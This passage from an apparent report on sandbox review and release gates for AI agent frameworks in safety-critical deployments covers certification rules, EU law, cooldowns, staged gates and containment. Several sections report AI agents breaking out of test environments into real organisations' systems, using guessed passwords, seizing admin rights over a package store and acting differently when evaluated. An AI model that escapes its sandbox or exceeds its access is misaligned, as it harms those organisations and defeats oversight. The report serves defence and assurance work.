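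Common Criteria certificates usually last five years, but CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) describes this period as administrative. Technically, certificates are valid only "at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict how attacks will develop, and users must decide whether the product is still suitable. At the past year's pace, OpenAI would release about 420 versions of its SDK in five years.

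The distributor can use most of this process without a certificate. Its weakness is that the developer analyses its own change, and a vendor that doesn't realise a change affects the boundary will report it as minor. The distributor could instead pay its reviewers for a few hours per upgrade to read the list of changes and identify which lines of the guarantee the changes affect. The reviewers need a precise record of what they first tested, so the distributor's report should include the version number of each evaluated component and the settings used in testing, as EU certification reports must.

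### Automated tests and the decay of a result

Many of the reviewers' attempts to break the isolation can be turned into small programs that run on every release. One might try to contact a machine on a dummy control-room network and another to read a file outside the working folder, with similar tests for the rest of the guarantee. Khan's tests of stop controls took this form. The distributor's contract should require the reviewers to hand over their programs, including those for attacks that failed. The distributor also needs a deliberately broken setup, such as one with the network left open, to confirm that the tests detect a breach, because a test that has stopped working would also show no breach.

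To see how much such tests could help, suppose that a guarantee held when the reviewers tested it and that each later release has the same chance *q* of breaking it. The chance that it still holds after *n* releases is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table gives the point at which a break becomes as likely as not, with two invented values of *q*.

| Chance that a release breaks the guarantee | Releases until a break is as likely as not | At the SDK's pace | At LangGraph's pace |
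|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 5% | 14 | 2 months | 4 months |

If *q* is 5%, automated tests catch four breaks in five, and the distributor rejects the releases that fail, the risk per release falls to about 1%. At the SDK's release pace, the review then stays useful for ten months instead of two. Releases vary, and most probably don't touch the boundary at all, so a team would do better to estimate *q* from the changes it can see than to rely on the average.

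Automated tests check only for problems someone has already thought of. They would probably catch an isolation default that the vendor has switched off, but could easily miss a new tool that runs commands somewhere else, because no test for it exists yet. They also don't protect against an improving attacker, who may use a method the reviewers didn't try.

### When to commission a fresh review

The conditions for a new review are easier to agree on before an upgrade is available and the operations department wants it. The distributor might settle on the following conditions.

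| What has changed | What the distributor does |
|---|---|
| New framework release with the same tools, settings and mechanism | Runs the automated tests and has a reviewer read the list of changes |
| New tool, new shared folder or new permitted connection | Has the reviewers test every line of the guarantee that it affects |
| Different mechanism, such as containers in place of microVMs | Commissions a full boundary test |
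| New model, or news of an escape from the same mechanism | Has the reviewers attack the unchanged software again |
| No single large change for a year | Compares the running system with the one the reviewers tested |

The row on new models corresponds to re-assessment under Common Criteria. It is probably the one teams forget, because nothing in the software prompts them to do it. It could also become the most expensive, because new models appear often. The distributor can reduce the cost by changing models less often, or by relying on a boundary that depends less on the attacker's skill.

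### What changes slowly enough to review once

A sceptic could reply that there is no point in reviewing a framework that changes weekly, because the review would be out of date when it arrived and keeping it usable would take a lot of work.

The objection that a review soon goes out of date is largely right for the framework's own controls. By the time a two-week examination of the SDK's approval logic or sandbox settings ends, OpenAI has usually released a newer version. A team that follows every release would get more from automated tests of those controls than from an occasional expert report.

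But much of what isolates the distributor's agent is outside the framework. A review of the underlying mechanism, such as the microVM or the kernel, could stay valid longer, because the mechanism's basic design doesn't change whenever somebody adds a tool to an agent framework. The mechanism has mostly held up in tests, though, so a review of it alone would cover only the part least likely to fail. Slow-changing mechanisms also need occasional repairs, as runc's flaws showed in 2025.

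The setup around the isolation mechanism is a better subject for review. It includes which machines the host can reach, which folders the host shares with the sandbox, which credentials the agent can reach, and which other programs open the agent's files. Several of the failures described earlier arose in places like these. The setup changes only when the distributor's engineers change it, which may happen a few times a year.

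A Common Criteria rule fits this division. According to CCDB, a change to software outside the evaluated boundary is likely to be minor if the interface stays the same, and major if it doesn't. The distributor could have its reviewers examine the microVM, its settings and the network path as one unit, with the framework outside it. The review would then stay valid after a new framework release, provided that the framework still runs all generated code in the microVM and doesn't request access to more folders, credentials or connections. A script can compare the requested access with the reviewed access at every upgrade.

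The division fails if the framework sets up the microVM and has a direct path to the control room, because any release could then bypass the reviewed unit. In that case, the distributor has to either put the whole framework behind the boundary or accept that its review will stay valid only until the next upgrade.

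## Which deployments are safety-critical, and what the rules require

A boundary review costs money and needs upkeep, so teams have to decide which deployments warrant one. A deployment is safety-critical if a failure could injure people or interrupt a service that lives depend on. This depends on how the agent is used rather than on the company's industry. An electricity company may use an agent only to answer questions about holiday leave, while a toy maker may let one control an industrial oven.

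Four questions help a team judge how serious a failure could be:

1. How bad is the worst plausible outcome?
2. Can anyone reverse it?
3. How long does a person have to notice the failure and step in?
4. Does the agent advise, act after approval, or act alone?

At the electricity distributor, a wrong switching order could kill a line worker, even if an engineer reopens the breaker within seconds. The agent only drafts orders, so the engineer has perhaps a few minutes to spot a mistake, but may still miss it. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment without it.

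The answers to the third and fourth questions change if the sandbox fails, because generated code that reaches the control room's systems acts without human involvement and leaves nobody time to step in. A team deciding whether to trust a sandbox should therefore classify the deployment by what the code could reach if the sandbox failed.

Without a limit, this approach would make almost every agent safety-critical, because an attacker with enough flaws to exploit can get nearly anywhere. A workable limit is to count the barriers that remain once code escapes the sandbox. If the code would also have to defeat a separately maintained and tested barrier, such as a one-way data link, people's safety doesn't depend on the sandbox alone. The distributor has no such barrier on its network path. The owner of the safety case has to judge how many barriers are enough.

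### Business-critical and high-risk systems

A system is business-critical if its failure would badly damage the organisation. An online shop's payment system is business-critical, but nobody gets hurt if it stops. CISA (2026) used the term "mission-critical" when announcing the guidance on agentic AI, and that term can also include systems whose failure would hurt nobody.

"High-risk" is a legal category in the EU's 2024 AI Act. It includes systems that sort job applications or assess people's credit, because these can violate people's rights even if they injure no one. An agent can also endanger lives without belonging to the category. A team that uses the legal label to decide which deployments need an isolation review will therefore review some that pose no physical danger and may miss some that do.

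### Three hard cases

**A coding agent that writes infusion-pump software.** An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and an overdose can kill. The agent never touches a pump, and its code may go through weeks of review and testing before it reaches a patient. If the agent merely writes a bad line of code, the manufacturer has plenty of time to catch it.

A sandbox failure could remove those safeguards. Code that escapes might alter the test results, or the machine that builds the released software, after the reviewers have finished. The deployment is safety-critical if the agent's host can reach either one and nothing else would reveal the change. If a separate team rebuilds the software from reviewed code on a machine that the agent can't reach, the sandbox matters much less, though the pump is still safety-critical.

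A hospital could treat its scheduling agent as two deployments, letting it manage outpatient appointments but only suggest changes to the emergency list. Moving a routine eye test by a week does little harm, and a receptionist can move it back, but delaying an emergency operation by an hour can be fatal.

That division works only if the sandbox, or the scheduling system's own permissions, keeps the agent away from the emergency list. The hospital also has to check what else the agent's credentials allow. If they allow changes to patient records, escaped code could alter a recorded allergy or drug dose, even though the agent's job is scheduling. Staff who can run the hospital on paper reduce the harm from an outage, but they might not notice a changed dose.

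**An office agent on the same network as a control system.** This agent summarises email and books meeting rooms, so its job looks harmless. Engineers often divide an industrial company's systems into levels using the Purdue Model, which puts sensors and switches at level 0 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners observe that language models typically work at the top two levels, possibly on data exported from the control network.

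If traffic can pass freely from the office network to the controllers, however, the office agent is safety-critical. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that poor separation between agent environments lets an attacker move from one compromised environment into others. This is probably the easiest of the three cases to overlook, because nobody asks the owner of the safety case about a meeting-room agent. It may also be the easiest to fix, because the office agent is no longer safety-critical once the two networks are properly separated, whichever framework it uses.

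### How IEC 61508 chooses an assessor

Functional safety engineers have long had to decide how independent an assessor should be. IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler before it explodes. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much risk it has to remove. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 means an average of one dangerous failure every 11 to 114 years. Each higher level allows a tenth as many failures, so SIL 4 means one every 11,000 to 114,000 years.

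The assessor must be more independent when the stakes are higher. The standard's 2010 edition measures the stakes by the consequence of failure for phases such as hazard analysis and operation, and by the SIL for design and construction. The required independence follows the same pattern on both scales, although the consequence alone doesn't determine the SIL.

| Consequence of failure | SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
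|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | A person who didn't do the work |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | An independent person, or a separate department if the case is harder |
| Several deaths | 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the case is harder |
| Very many deaths | 4 | A separate organisation |

A case is harder if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the developers have little experience with similar designs. An agent framework in a control room would probably meet all three conditions.

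The distributor can use the table only by analogy, because its agent analyses alarms and does not perform a safety function in the standard's sense. The possible death of one line worker would require an assessor from a separate department. If cutting off a hospital could kill several patients, the assessor would have to come from a separate organisation. A review by a separate department would be cheaper, and the distributor's safety department could do it because it neither built the framework nor needs the upgrade.

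IEC 61508 also requires a broader assessment than a test of the isolation boundary. Assessors judge whether the whole system achieves functional safety. Much of their work concerns faults and mistakes, but the standard also expects a security analysis where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable.

Another of its rules requires developers to treat all the software on a computer as safety-related if any of it is, unless the design ensures that failures in the other software can't adversely affect the safety functions. Whoever claims that the software is isolated must therefore prove it. If the rule were applied to agents, a release note would not be enough, but it would still be unclear whether the proof should come from tests, analysis or both.

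### What each set of rules demands

None of the rules below requires an independent test of the isolation guarantee in the buyer's own configuration, which is what proponents of waiting call for. Some require an outside assessment of a product, which may cover its isolation.

| Rules | When they apply | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, hypervisors and container runtimes | From 11 December 2027 | Independent assessment of general security requirements, with an exception for open source |
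| EU Cyber Resilience Act, agent frameworks | From 11 December 2027 | Probably self-assessment by the vendor |
| EU AI Act, safety components in electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 | Self-assessment |
| EU AI Act, AI in products with their own safety laws | From 2 August 2028 | Independent assessment where the product's own law requires it |
| US medical device rules | Now | Evidence from the manufacturer, which the regulator may examine |
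| Government guidance on industrial AI and on agents | Not binding | Neither |

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the sandbox inside a framework

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold there. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but stricter procedures apply to "important" products, which the act divides into two classes.

Hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and container runtimes are in Class II. Their manufacturers must either involve an outside body or obtain a European security certificate. A manufacturer that uses an outside body can choose to have it examine the product's design or mainly the manufacturer's quality system. The second option resembles process certification and gives a buyer less direct evidence about the isolation boundary.

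An agent framework that contains a sandbox probably doesn't belong in Class II. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) classifies a product by its core functionality, so a news app with a built-in browser does not count as a browser, and a smartphone does not count as an operating system. By the same reasoning, a framework whose main function is to run an agent's work would not count as a container runtime just because it includes one. This is an inference, because the regulation doesn't mention agent frameworks. It puts browsers with built-in AI agents in Class I, and their manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment if they fully apply recognised standards.

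| Product | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Commercial microVM or container product whose main function is isolation | Class II, with outside assessment |
| Open-source version of the same product, supplied commercially | Class II, but the manufacturer may assess it itself if it publishes the technical documentation |
| Agent framework with a sandbox inside | Ordinary product, with self-assessment |
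| Sandbox rented from a separate cloud company | Outside the act, though other EU security rules may apply to the company |

The same isolation code can therefore need an outside assessment when a company sells it alone, but not when a company sells it as part of a framework. The framework's vendor must still choose components carefully and show that the whole product is secure. But the vendor is assessing its own work, and the failures described earlier often arose where a sound isolation mechanism interacted with the newer code around it.

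Many sandboxes rely on open-source programs such as runc, and the European Union exempts open-source software from most of the act's duties when nobody supplies it commercially. The exemption seems reasonable for volunteers, who can't pay for an assessment each time a company uses their work, but it means a team can't assume that anyone has independently assessed the program that creates its containers.

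Even a full outside assessment may not answer the distributor's question. The act requires products to have a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorised access and as few openings for attackers as the design allows. It also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but this does little about undiscovered flaws. An assessor of a hypervisor would presumably examine how well it separates virtual machines, but would not examine the distributor's network path, where most of the danger lies.

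Under the rules, an assessor may not have designed or sold the product it assesses, may use that product only where its own operations need it, and may not offer consultancy that threatens its independence. Its staff's pay may not depend on the result of the assessment. These rules resolve some of the questions about who controls a review, although the manufacturer still pays the fee.

The act could also help the distributor because, from December 2027, vendors must tell users about a product's security properties, its intended environment, and foreseeable uses that could create serious risks. This should supply some of the detail missing from the phrase "isolated execution". Vendors must also release security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible, so the distributor could install a fix without also accepting a new, untested tool.

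The European Union also lets buyers set stricter requirements for their own purposes, so the distributor can demand a boundary test in its contract even though the law doesn't require one.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

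The list includes safety components used in managing and operating electricity supply. Lawyers could disagree about whether the distributor's agent is a safety component. A wrong draft could contribute to a death, which suggests that it is, but a control engineer makes every decision, and the agent is meant to save time.

If the agent is high-risk, the distributor probably has the duties of a provider, because it assembled the system from a framework and put it into service itself. The distributor would have to make the system resilient against outsiders who exploit its flaws, document this and assess its own compliance. The act doesn't require an outside body to take part in that assessment for electricity supply.

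The act requires a company that supplies such a provider with a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. This could help the distributor obtain the source code for a review. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but their code is already public.

A high-risk AI product that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and properly declares this, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. If the product is of a kind that needs an outside assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, such as a hypervisor, it still needs one even when the AI Act allows self-assessment.

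### Medical devices in the United States

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. In the United States, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their own evidence of how they will find and repair vulnerabilities, along with a list of the device's software components.

The FDA's guidance on these submissions recommends that manufacturers report how independent their security testers were from the developers, and recognises that a third party may sometimes be necessary. It also recommends that manufacturers submit any third party's original report, which makes it harder to leave out unfavourable findings. However, this advice is about testing the device, and a coding agent is not part of a device such as an infusion pump.

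The agent that helped write the pump's software would more likely come under the FDA's quality rules. Since February 2026, these have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers. A manufacturer must validate software used in its quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. If a coding agent falls under this rule, the manufacturer could have to validate it again when the framework is updated. The manufacturer can do the validation itself and doesn't have to include an attempt to escape the sandbox.

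The hospital scheduling agent may fall entirely outside device rules. US law excludes software for a health facility's administrative support, and lists appointment schedules as an example. The exclusion is sensible for most scheduling software, but a legal category can be a poor guide to how serious a failure would be. A hospital that lets an agent reorder emergency operations should not assume the agent is low-risk because the law classes it as administrative.

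### Official advice on industrial AI and on agents

Government guidance fits the distributor's situation better than the laws do, but it can't require anyone to test. CISA and its partners advise operators of industrial plants to treat an AI system like any other new control technology. Operators should try it on test equipment first where possible, check its effects on safety, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They should also limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop.

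The same agencies advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI. Conventional software can already group alarms by fixed rules. If it handled storms well enough, the distributor would not need the agent or a review of its sandbox. The agent may well handle free text and unusual faults better, but the distributor should have to show that this advantage is worth the risk.

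The May 2026 guidance on agents is more cautious. It recommends deploying agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes it as advising organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", until evaluation methods and standards mature. TinyFish concludes that current methods cannot certify agents as safe, which goes further than the quoted advice. Even if that conclusion is right, tests of a narrow claim could still be useful.

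The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. An agent's good behaviour in the sandbox may therefore be weak evidence that the boundary holds, which is another reason for reviewers to run their own hostile programs.

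## Release gates: the options between adopting and refusing

A release gate is a condition that a software version must meet before it goes into production or gains more authority there. An independent review of the sandbox can serve as one, but a team that says it is waiting for a review could be doing anything from pausing for two weeks to refusing to adopt the software without saying so.

### What waiting means

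A team waits for a review if it withholds a stated authority from a stated version until a stated event. It has to settle four things in advance:

- which event ends the wait
- on what date the wait ends anyway, and what happens then
- who may waive the condition
- what runs in the meantime

The developers of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many providers' language models, paused new releases in 2026 after attackers published malicious versions. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces their notice, in which they give no date but say the pause will end once they complete a wider review and confirm that the release path is safe. The second condition matters because the review could be completed and still find a serious problem.

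Valere, a company that wanted to use the personal agent OpenClaw, gave a team 60 days to investigate how to secure it, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. If that didn't look achievable in a reasonable time, Valere would do without the agent. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) records that other companies, including Meta, banned OpenClaw over security concerns. Such a ban is a refusal if it has no condition for lifting it.

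The electricity distributor's operations department shouldn't be able to waive the condition, since it will want the upgrade most during a storm. The owner of the safety case could waive it in writing, for a limited time and with a substitute safeguard, such as unplugging the host from the control-room network. The most likely reason for a waiver is a security fix, which could be released after the automated tests and a reviewer's reading of the changes, without a full boundary test.

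The distributor's rule might then read as follows. Version 4.0 may not run on the control-room host until outside testers have spent five days trying to reach the control-room network from generated code and have failed. If there is no result by the end of January, the distributor postpones the upgrade until spring. Only the owner of the safety case may waive the rule. Until version 4.0 is allowed to run, the old version works on alarm files that an engineer copies to a separate machine, and if that is too slow in a storm, engineers sort the alarms without the agent.

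### Cooldowns

A cooldown, by contrast, is a fixed wait that ends even if nobody has looked at the release. It gives other people time to notice problems before the team adopts it.

Dependabot is GitHub's tool for proposing updates to the packages a project depends on. Since July 2026, it has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates are exempt, and projects can change the delay.

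A cooldown works well against attacks like the one on LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the malware collected credentials from any machine that installed the package. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package about two and a half hours after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had been downloaded over 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. With a three-day cooldown, none of these installations would have fetched the malicious versions. Pinning also protected LiteLLM's official container image, which fixed the versions of its dependencies, according to the notice that METU reproduces.

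Other attacks have been similarly brief. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, an advocate of cooldowns, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of under a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Both samples include only detected attacks, so they probably underrepresent slow ones.

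Far less is known about how well cooldowns work across ordinary projects. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Between July 2025, when GitHub introduced the option, and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) adopted a cooldown. Security played a part in 83 of the 92 cases where a motive could be identified. In 43 of those 83, a warning from a program that checks code and settings for security problems prompted the change, so many maintainers may have acted more to clear the warning than because they had weighed the risk.

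The most common delay was seven days, used in 157 of 244 settings (64%). A repository can have several settings, one for each kind of package. No repository had abandoned cooldowns altogether by the end of the period. Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption but didn't count how many malicious releases the adopters avoided. They write that their study doesn't establish either seven days or GitHub's three as the best delay.

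A common objection to waiting before installing a new release is that those who wait free-ride on those who install first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes this objection and proposes that the package registry hold every new release in a queue for a few days before distributing it. Maintainers would get a notice and could spot a release that none of them had authorised before anyone installed it. This seems fairer than leaving the discovery to whoever installs first. Until registries do it, a distributor can defend free-riding, because a hobbyist who installs a bad release usually has less to lose than a line crew. In practice, though, early adopters only notice failures that show up in their own setups, and few of them connect an agent to substations.

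### Why a week exposes malware but few design flaws

Malicious code has to act to benefit an attacker, and its actions can leave evidence. The LiteLLM malware ran on installation and sent data to an outside address, so many machines produced the same evidence at once, and PyPI received 13 reports. Google Cloud's threat researchers likewise describe attacks through open-source packages as "noisy" and say they are often discovered much faster than traditional supply-chain compromises.

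A gap in a sandbox produces no such evidence. The software installs and runs normally, and the gap has no effect until an agent or an attacker uses it. A thousand early adopters could run version 4.0 for a week without any of them trying to reach a forbidden network.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 890 known flaws in the packages that 52 open-source language-model repositories use. The median time from the first affected version to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally.

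If flaws surfaced at a constant rate with that median, the share that was public after *t* months would be

1 − 2^(−*t*/56.2).

That comes to about 0.3% of such flaws exposed after a week and 14% after a year. The real rate is higher at first, since Liu and colleagues found that many flaws became public within months while others took over a decade. A week may therefore reveal more than 0.3%, but probably still very little. Exposing half of such flaws would take a cooldown of nearly five years, which no team could use.

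The 56.2 months is a rough guide at best for agent frameworks. The repositories hold the code of language models, and three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the flaws. The most common type of flaw lets someone crash or stall a program, which has little to do with isolation. The starting dates also depend on lists of affected versions, which may include old versions that nobody checked, and that would make the delay look too long. On the other hand, the data leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

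GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown also does little against slow, deliberate attacks, such as a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A review might catch some of these, but it can't catch a component that doesn't exist yet. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an add-on for agents was harmless when reviewers could have examined it, but later fetched a malicious component because its author hadn't pinned that component to a fixed version. The distributor's gate should therefore prohibit anything that downloads unpinned code while the agent runs. A cooldown on the remaining downloads then takes almost no effort and covers the risk that a review handles worst.

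### Five gates for the electricity distributor

The distributor could give version 4.0 its authority in stages, using five gates. Each gate would require its own evidence and have its own reason to stop.

| Gate | What the agent may do | Evidence needed | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bench | Run programs beside a dummy control-room network | Automated tests and outside testers fail to reach the dummy network | Any traffic arrives there, or the bench has a live connection |
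| Copied data | Analyse alarm files from past storms | It finds the first fault at least as often as fixed-rule software, and planted instructions have no effect | A planted instruction changes what it does |
| Read-only access | Receive live alarms, with nobody acting on its output | Its analyses of several storms agree with what engineers later established | Any attempt to open an unapproved connection |
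| Approved drafts | Draft switching orders that an engineer issues in another system | About 300 drafts in a row without a dangerous error | A dangerous draft, or engineers who no longer read drafts properly |
| Limited action | Ask substation meters for a fresh reading, up to a set number per hour | Every request in the log matches one that the meters received | Any other action, or repeated attempts to exceed the limit |

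The test bench has to actually be offline. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the test environment, which another company supplied, had a live internet connection. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares these cases with those at OpenAI and Google and concludes that operators must verify a boundary while the agent is running. He works largely from the companies' own accounts and hasn't yet tested the scheme he proposes, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the scheme. A small program on the distributor's host could try every minute to contact a harmless marker machine on the forbidden network and raise an alarm if it got a reply.

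Copied data lets the distributor compare the agent's answers with known ones. The files should include storms in which the alarms don't show which fault came first, so the correct output is "undetermined". Raftari links much of the OpenAI agents' behaviour to extremely hard or unsolved tasks and argues that an agent needs a permitted way to give up.

The connection itself should be read-only, because a read-only account won't stop an agent that can find another password. During tests in May 2026, Google's Gemini model used a guessed password and two publicly exposed credentials to enter the systems of three organisations. Google said the model stopped each time, but by then it had already got in. The distributor's stopping condition therefore applies to attempts to gain access.

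Someone or something also has to act on the condition. According to Raftari, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning for open network connections on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. About two weeks later, agents from these evaluations were inside Hugging Face's systems. An automatic cut-off would be safer than an email to a team busy with a storm, as long as the engineers can work without the agent.

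The engineer issues each drafted order in a separate system because the approval pause failed in every framework in which Khan could test it. The figure of 300 was chosen because, if 1% of drafts were dangerously wrong, the chance of seeing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the distributor would need about 3,000 drafts. At 20 drafts per storm, that would take 150 storms, and more in practice because drafts from the same storm resemble each other. Such evidence can justify letting engineers use the drafts, but it is unlikely ever to justify issuing orders without an engineer.

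The distributor can check that reviewers still read the drafts by including known errors in drills. It can also treat any approval request that nobody answers in time as refused, a rule taken from CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, which describes how the security company contains its own hacking agents.

Many distributors should probably never pass the last gate. CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions, so requesting a meter reading is about the most an agent should be allowed to do. Even that request needs a path into the control network, and a program that escaped its isolation might use that path for something else.

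A good record at the later gates is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Three hundred sound drafts show that the agent does its job in ordinary storms, when nobody is attacking it and it has no reason to leave the sandbox. The sandbox boundary needs a separate test, repeated at each gate that changes the sandbox's connections.

The distributor can keep working during that test. Outside testers can use one spare host while engineers run the agent on copied data on another. Only the step at which the agent first shares a network with the control room has to wait for the result. With an ordinary connection, that step is read-only access, but it is limited action if the alarms arrive over a physical one-way link and the engineer retypes orders from a separate screen.

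### Outer containment

The one-way link is an example of outer containment, which surrounds the whole framework. NVIDIA's security testers consider three such controls mandatory for coding agents: no network connections except to known destinations, no writing outside the working folder, and no writing to configuration files anywhere.

They want the operating system to enforce these limits because a framework can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor or control it afterward, including any other programs it launches. Operating system restrictions apply to every program inside the isolated environment, however it started.

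NVIDIA also ranks the exceptions. Some files stay off limits even if a user approves access, and risky actions need new approval each time. Nobody, including a control engineer, should be able to approve access to the distributor's control-room network on the spot.

Outer containment helps most if it fails for different reasons than the framework's own sandbox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sandbox has a 20% chance of failing against some attacker and the outer barrier has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, both fail 2% of the time. Now suppose that a shared flaw with a 5% chance of being exploitable defeats both, while each barrier's overall chance of failing stays the same. Both then fail 5.8% of the time, almost three times as often. Removing the shared flaw would reduce the risk more than adding a third barrier with the same flaw.

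The shared weakness can take several forms:

- **The kernel.** If the distributor puts a container around a framework that also uses containers, one kernel flaw can defeat both. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine instead.
- **Settings.** If the outer barrier reads its rules from a folder that the agent can write to, the agent can change them.
- **Helper programs.** The outer barrier also has to enclose the automatic scripts that run outside the framework's sandbox.
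- **Credentials.** An outer barrier doesn't help if the agent holds a password that opens the system behind it. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent.
- **Services.** At OpenAI, the agents obtained administrator rights over the software package store that had served them as an exit and a message board, as Raftari points out. Several separate sandboxes therefore depended on the security of one service.

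CrowdStrike's own design has seven layers, from a segmented network and a dedicated virtual machine to limits on individual programs and on spending. The company acknowledges that its limits on individual programs can't withstand a kernel flaw, so it never uses them without a container or virtual machine. It also requires a new control before it approves any new way for an agent to act. That rule would apply to a release like the imagined 4.1, which adds a tool for running commands.

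CrowdStrike reports that none of its hacking agents has escaped so far. This is the vendor's own account of its product range and methods, and no outsider has publicly confirmed it. Some isolation layers may be switched off in a given experiment, so the record doesn't show how well all the layers work together or which ones prevented escapes.

For the distributor, a physical one-way link shares almost nothing with the framework. They have no kernel in common, the agent can't reach the link's settings, and the link has no password to steal. But it doesn't stop hostile text or incorrect drafts.

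### What organisations do in practice

There is more survey data on whether organisations assess AI tools before using them than on whether they wait for an outside reviewer's result. In the best-documented survey, from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37% a year earlier.

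The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third of the organisations have no review process. Only periodic review might catch a change in a later release, and even that may not cover every release.

After screening, the sample contained 804 people from 92 countries, surveyed between 25 August and 1 October 2025. The World Economic Forum says they included 316 heads of information security, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. Senior people like these may well overstate how consistently their staff follow a process. The question also covers every AI tool, from a translation service to a control-room agent, and a "process" could be a questionnaire that the vendor fills in. The 64% is therefore an upper limit on the share of organisations that test isolation, and the share that wait for independent testers is probably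 far smaller.

The World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre has partners that sell security products or services, including Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, IBM and Accenture. This commercial tie is looser than a vendor paying for its own survey.

Repository records look worse than executives' answers. Of the 52 language-model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, only 9 had accepted changes that addressed vulnerabilities. When a repository pinned a dependency to one exact version, that version had a known flaw in 19.8% of cases. A distributor that pins an old version during a review may therefore be keeping a known flaw, so it should check that version for known vulnerabilities on the first day of the wait and again before extending it.

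## What delay costs, and when waiting pays

The distributor's loss from waiting for a review depends on what it runs in the meantime. If it has never used an agent, it goes another two months without whatever benefit the agent would have brought. If it already uses one, it stays on the old version, which may have flaws that the new one fixes. The fourth premise of the case for waiting is that the loss from waiting is smaller than the harm it prevents, and that no less burdensome measure works as well. Because the losses differ, this premise can hold for a first adoption and fail for an upgrade.

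Some of the benefits lost to delay may be safety benefits. During a storm, an agent that quickly finds the first fault could help engineers restore a hospital's supply sooner. It could also spare a tired engineer an hour of sorting alarms before she writes a switching order. But the distributor doesn't yet know how well the agent does these tasks, so it can't assume that each month of delay puts people at risk. The trial on copied alarm files, which can run during the review, would give it some idea.

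For an upgrade, the cost of delay depends mostly on whether attackers use the flaws in the old version.

### Attacks on Langflow

Attackers have repeatedly exploited Langflow, a tool for building agents and workflows. At least five entries in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which lists flaws that attackers have used in practice, concern Langflow. The table shows the first four, which the US standards agency NIST and the vulnerability database GCVE also reproduce. The deadlines apply to US federal agencies.

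| Added to the catalogue | Kind of flaw | Time allowed for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Missing authentication | 21 days |
| 25 March 2026 | Code injection | 14 days |
| 21 May 2026 | Failure to check where a request came from | 14 days |
| 7 July 2026 | One user could run another user's workflow | 3 days |

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-55255*, the July flaw entered the public record on 23 June, two weeks before CISA listed it. A team that started a two-month review of the repaired version on 23 June would have kept using the vulnerable one until late August, unless it made an exception.

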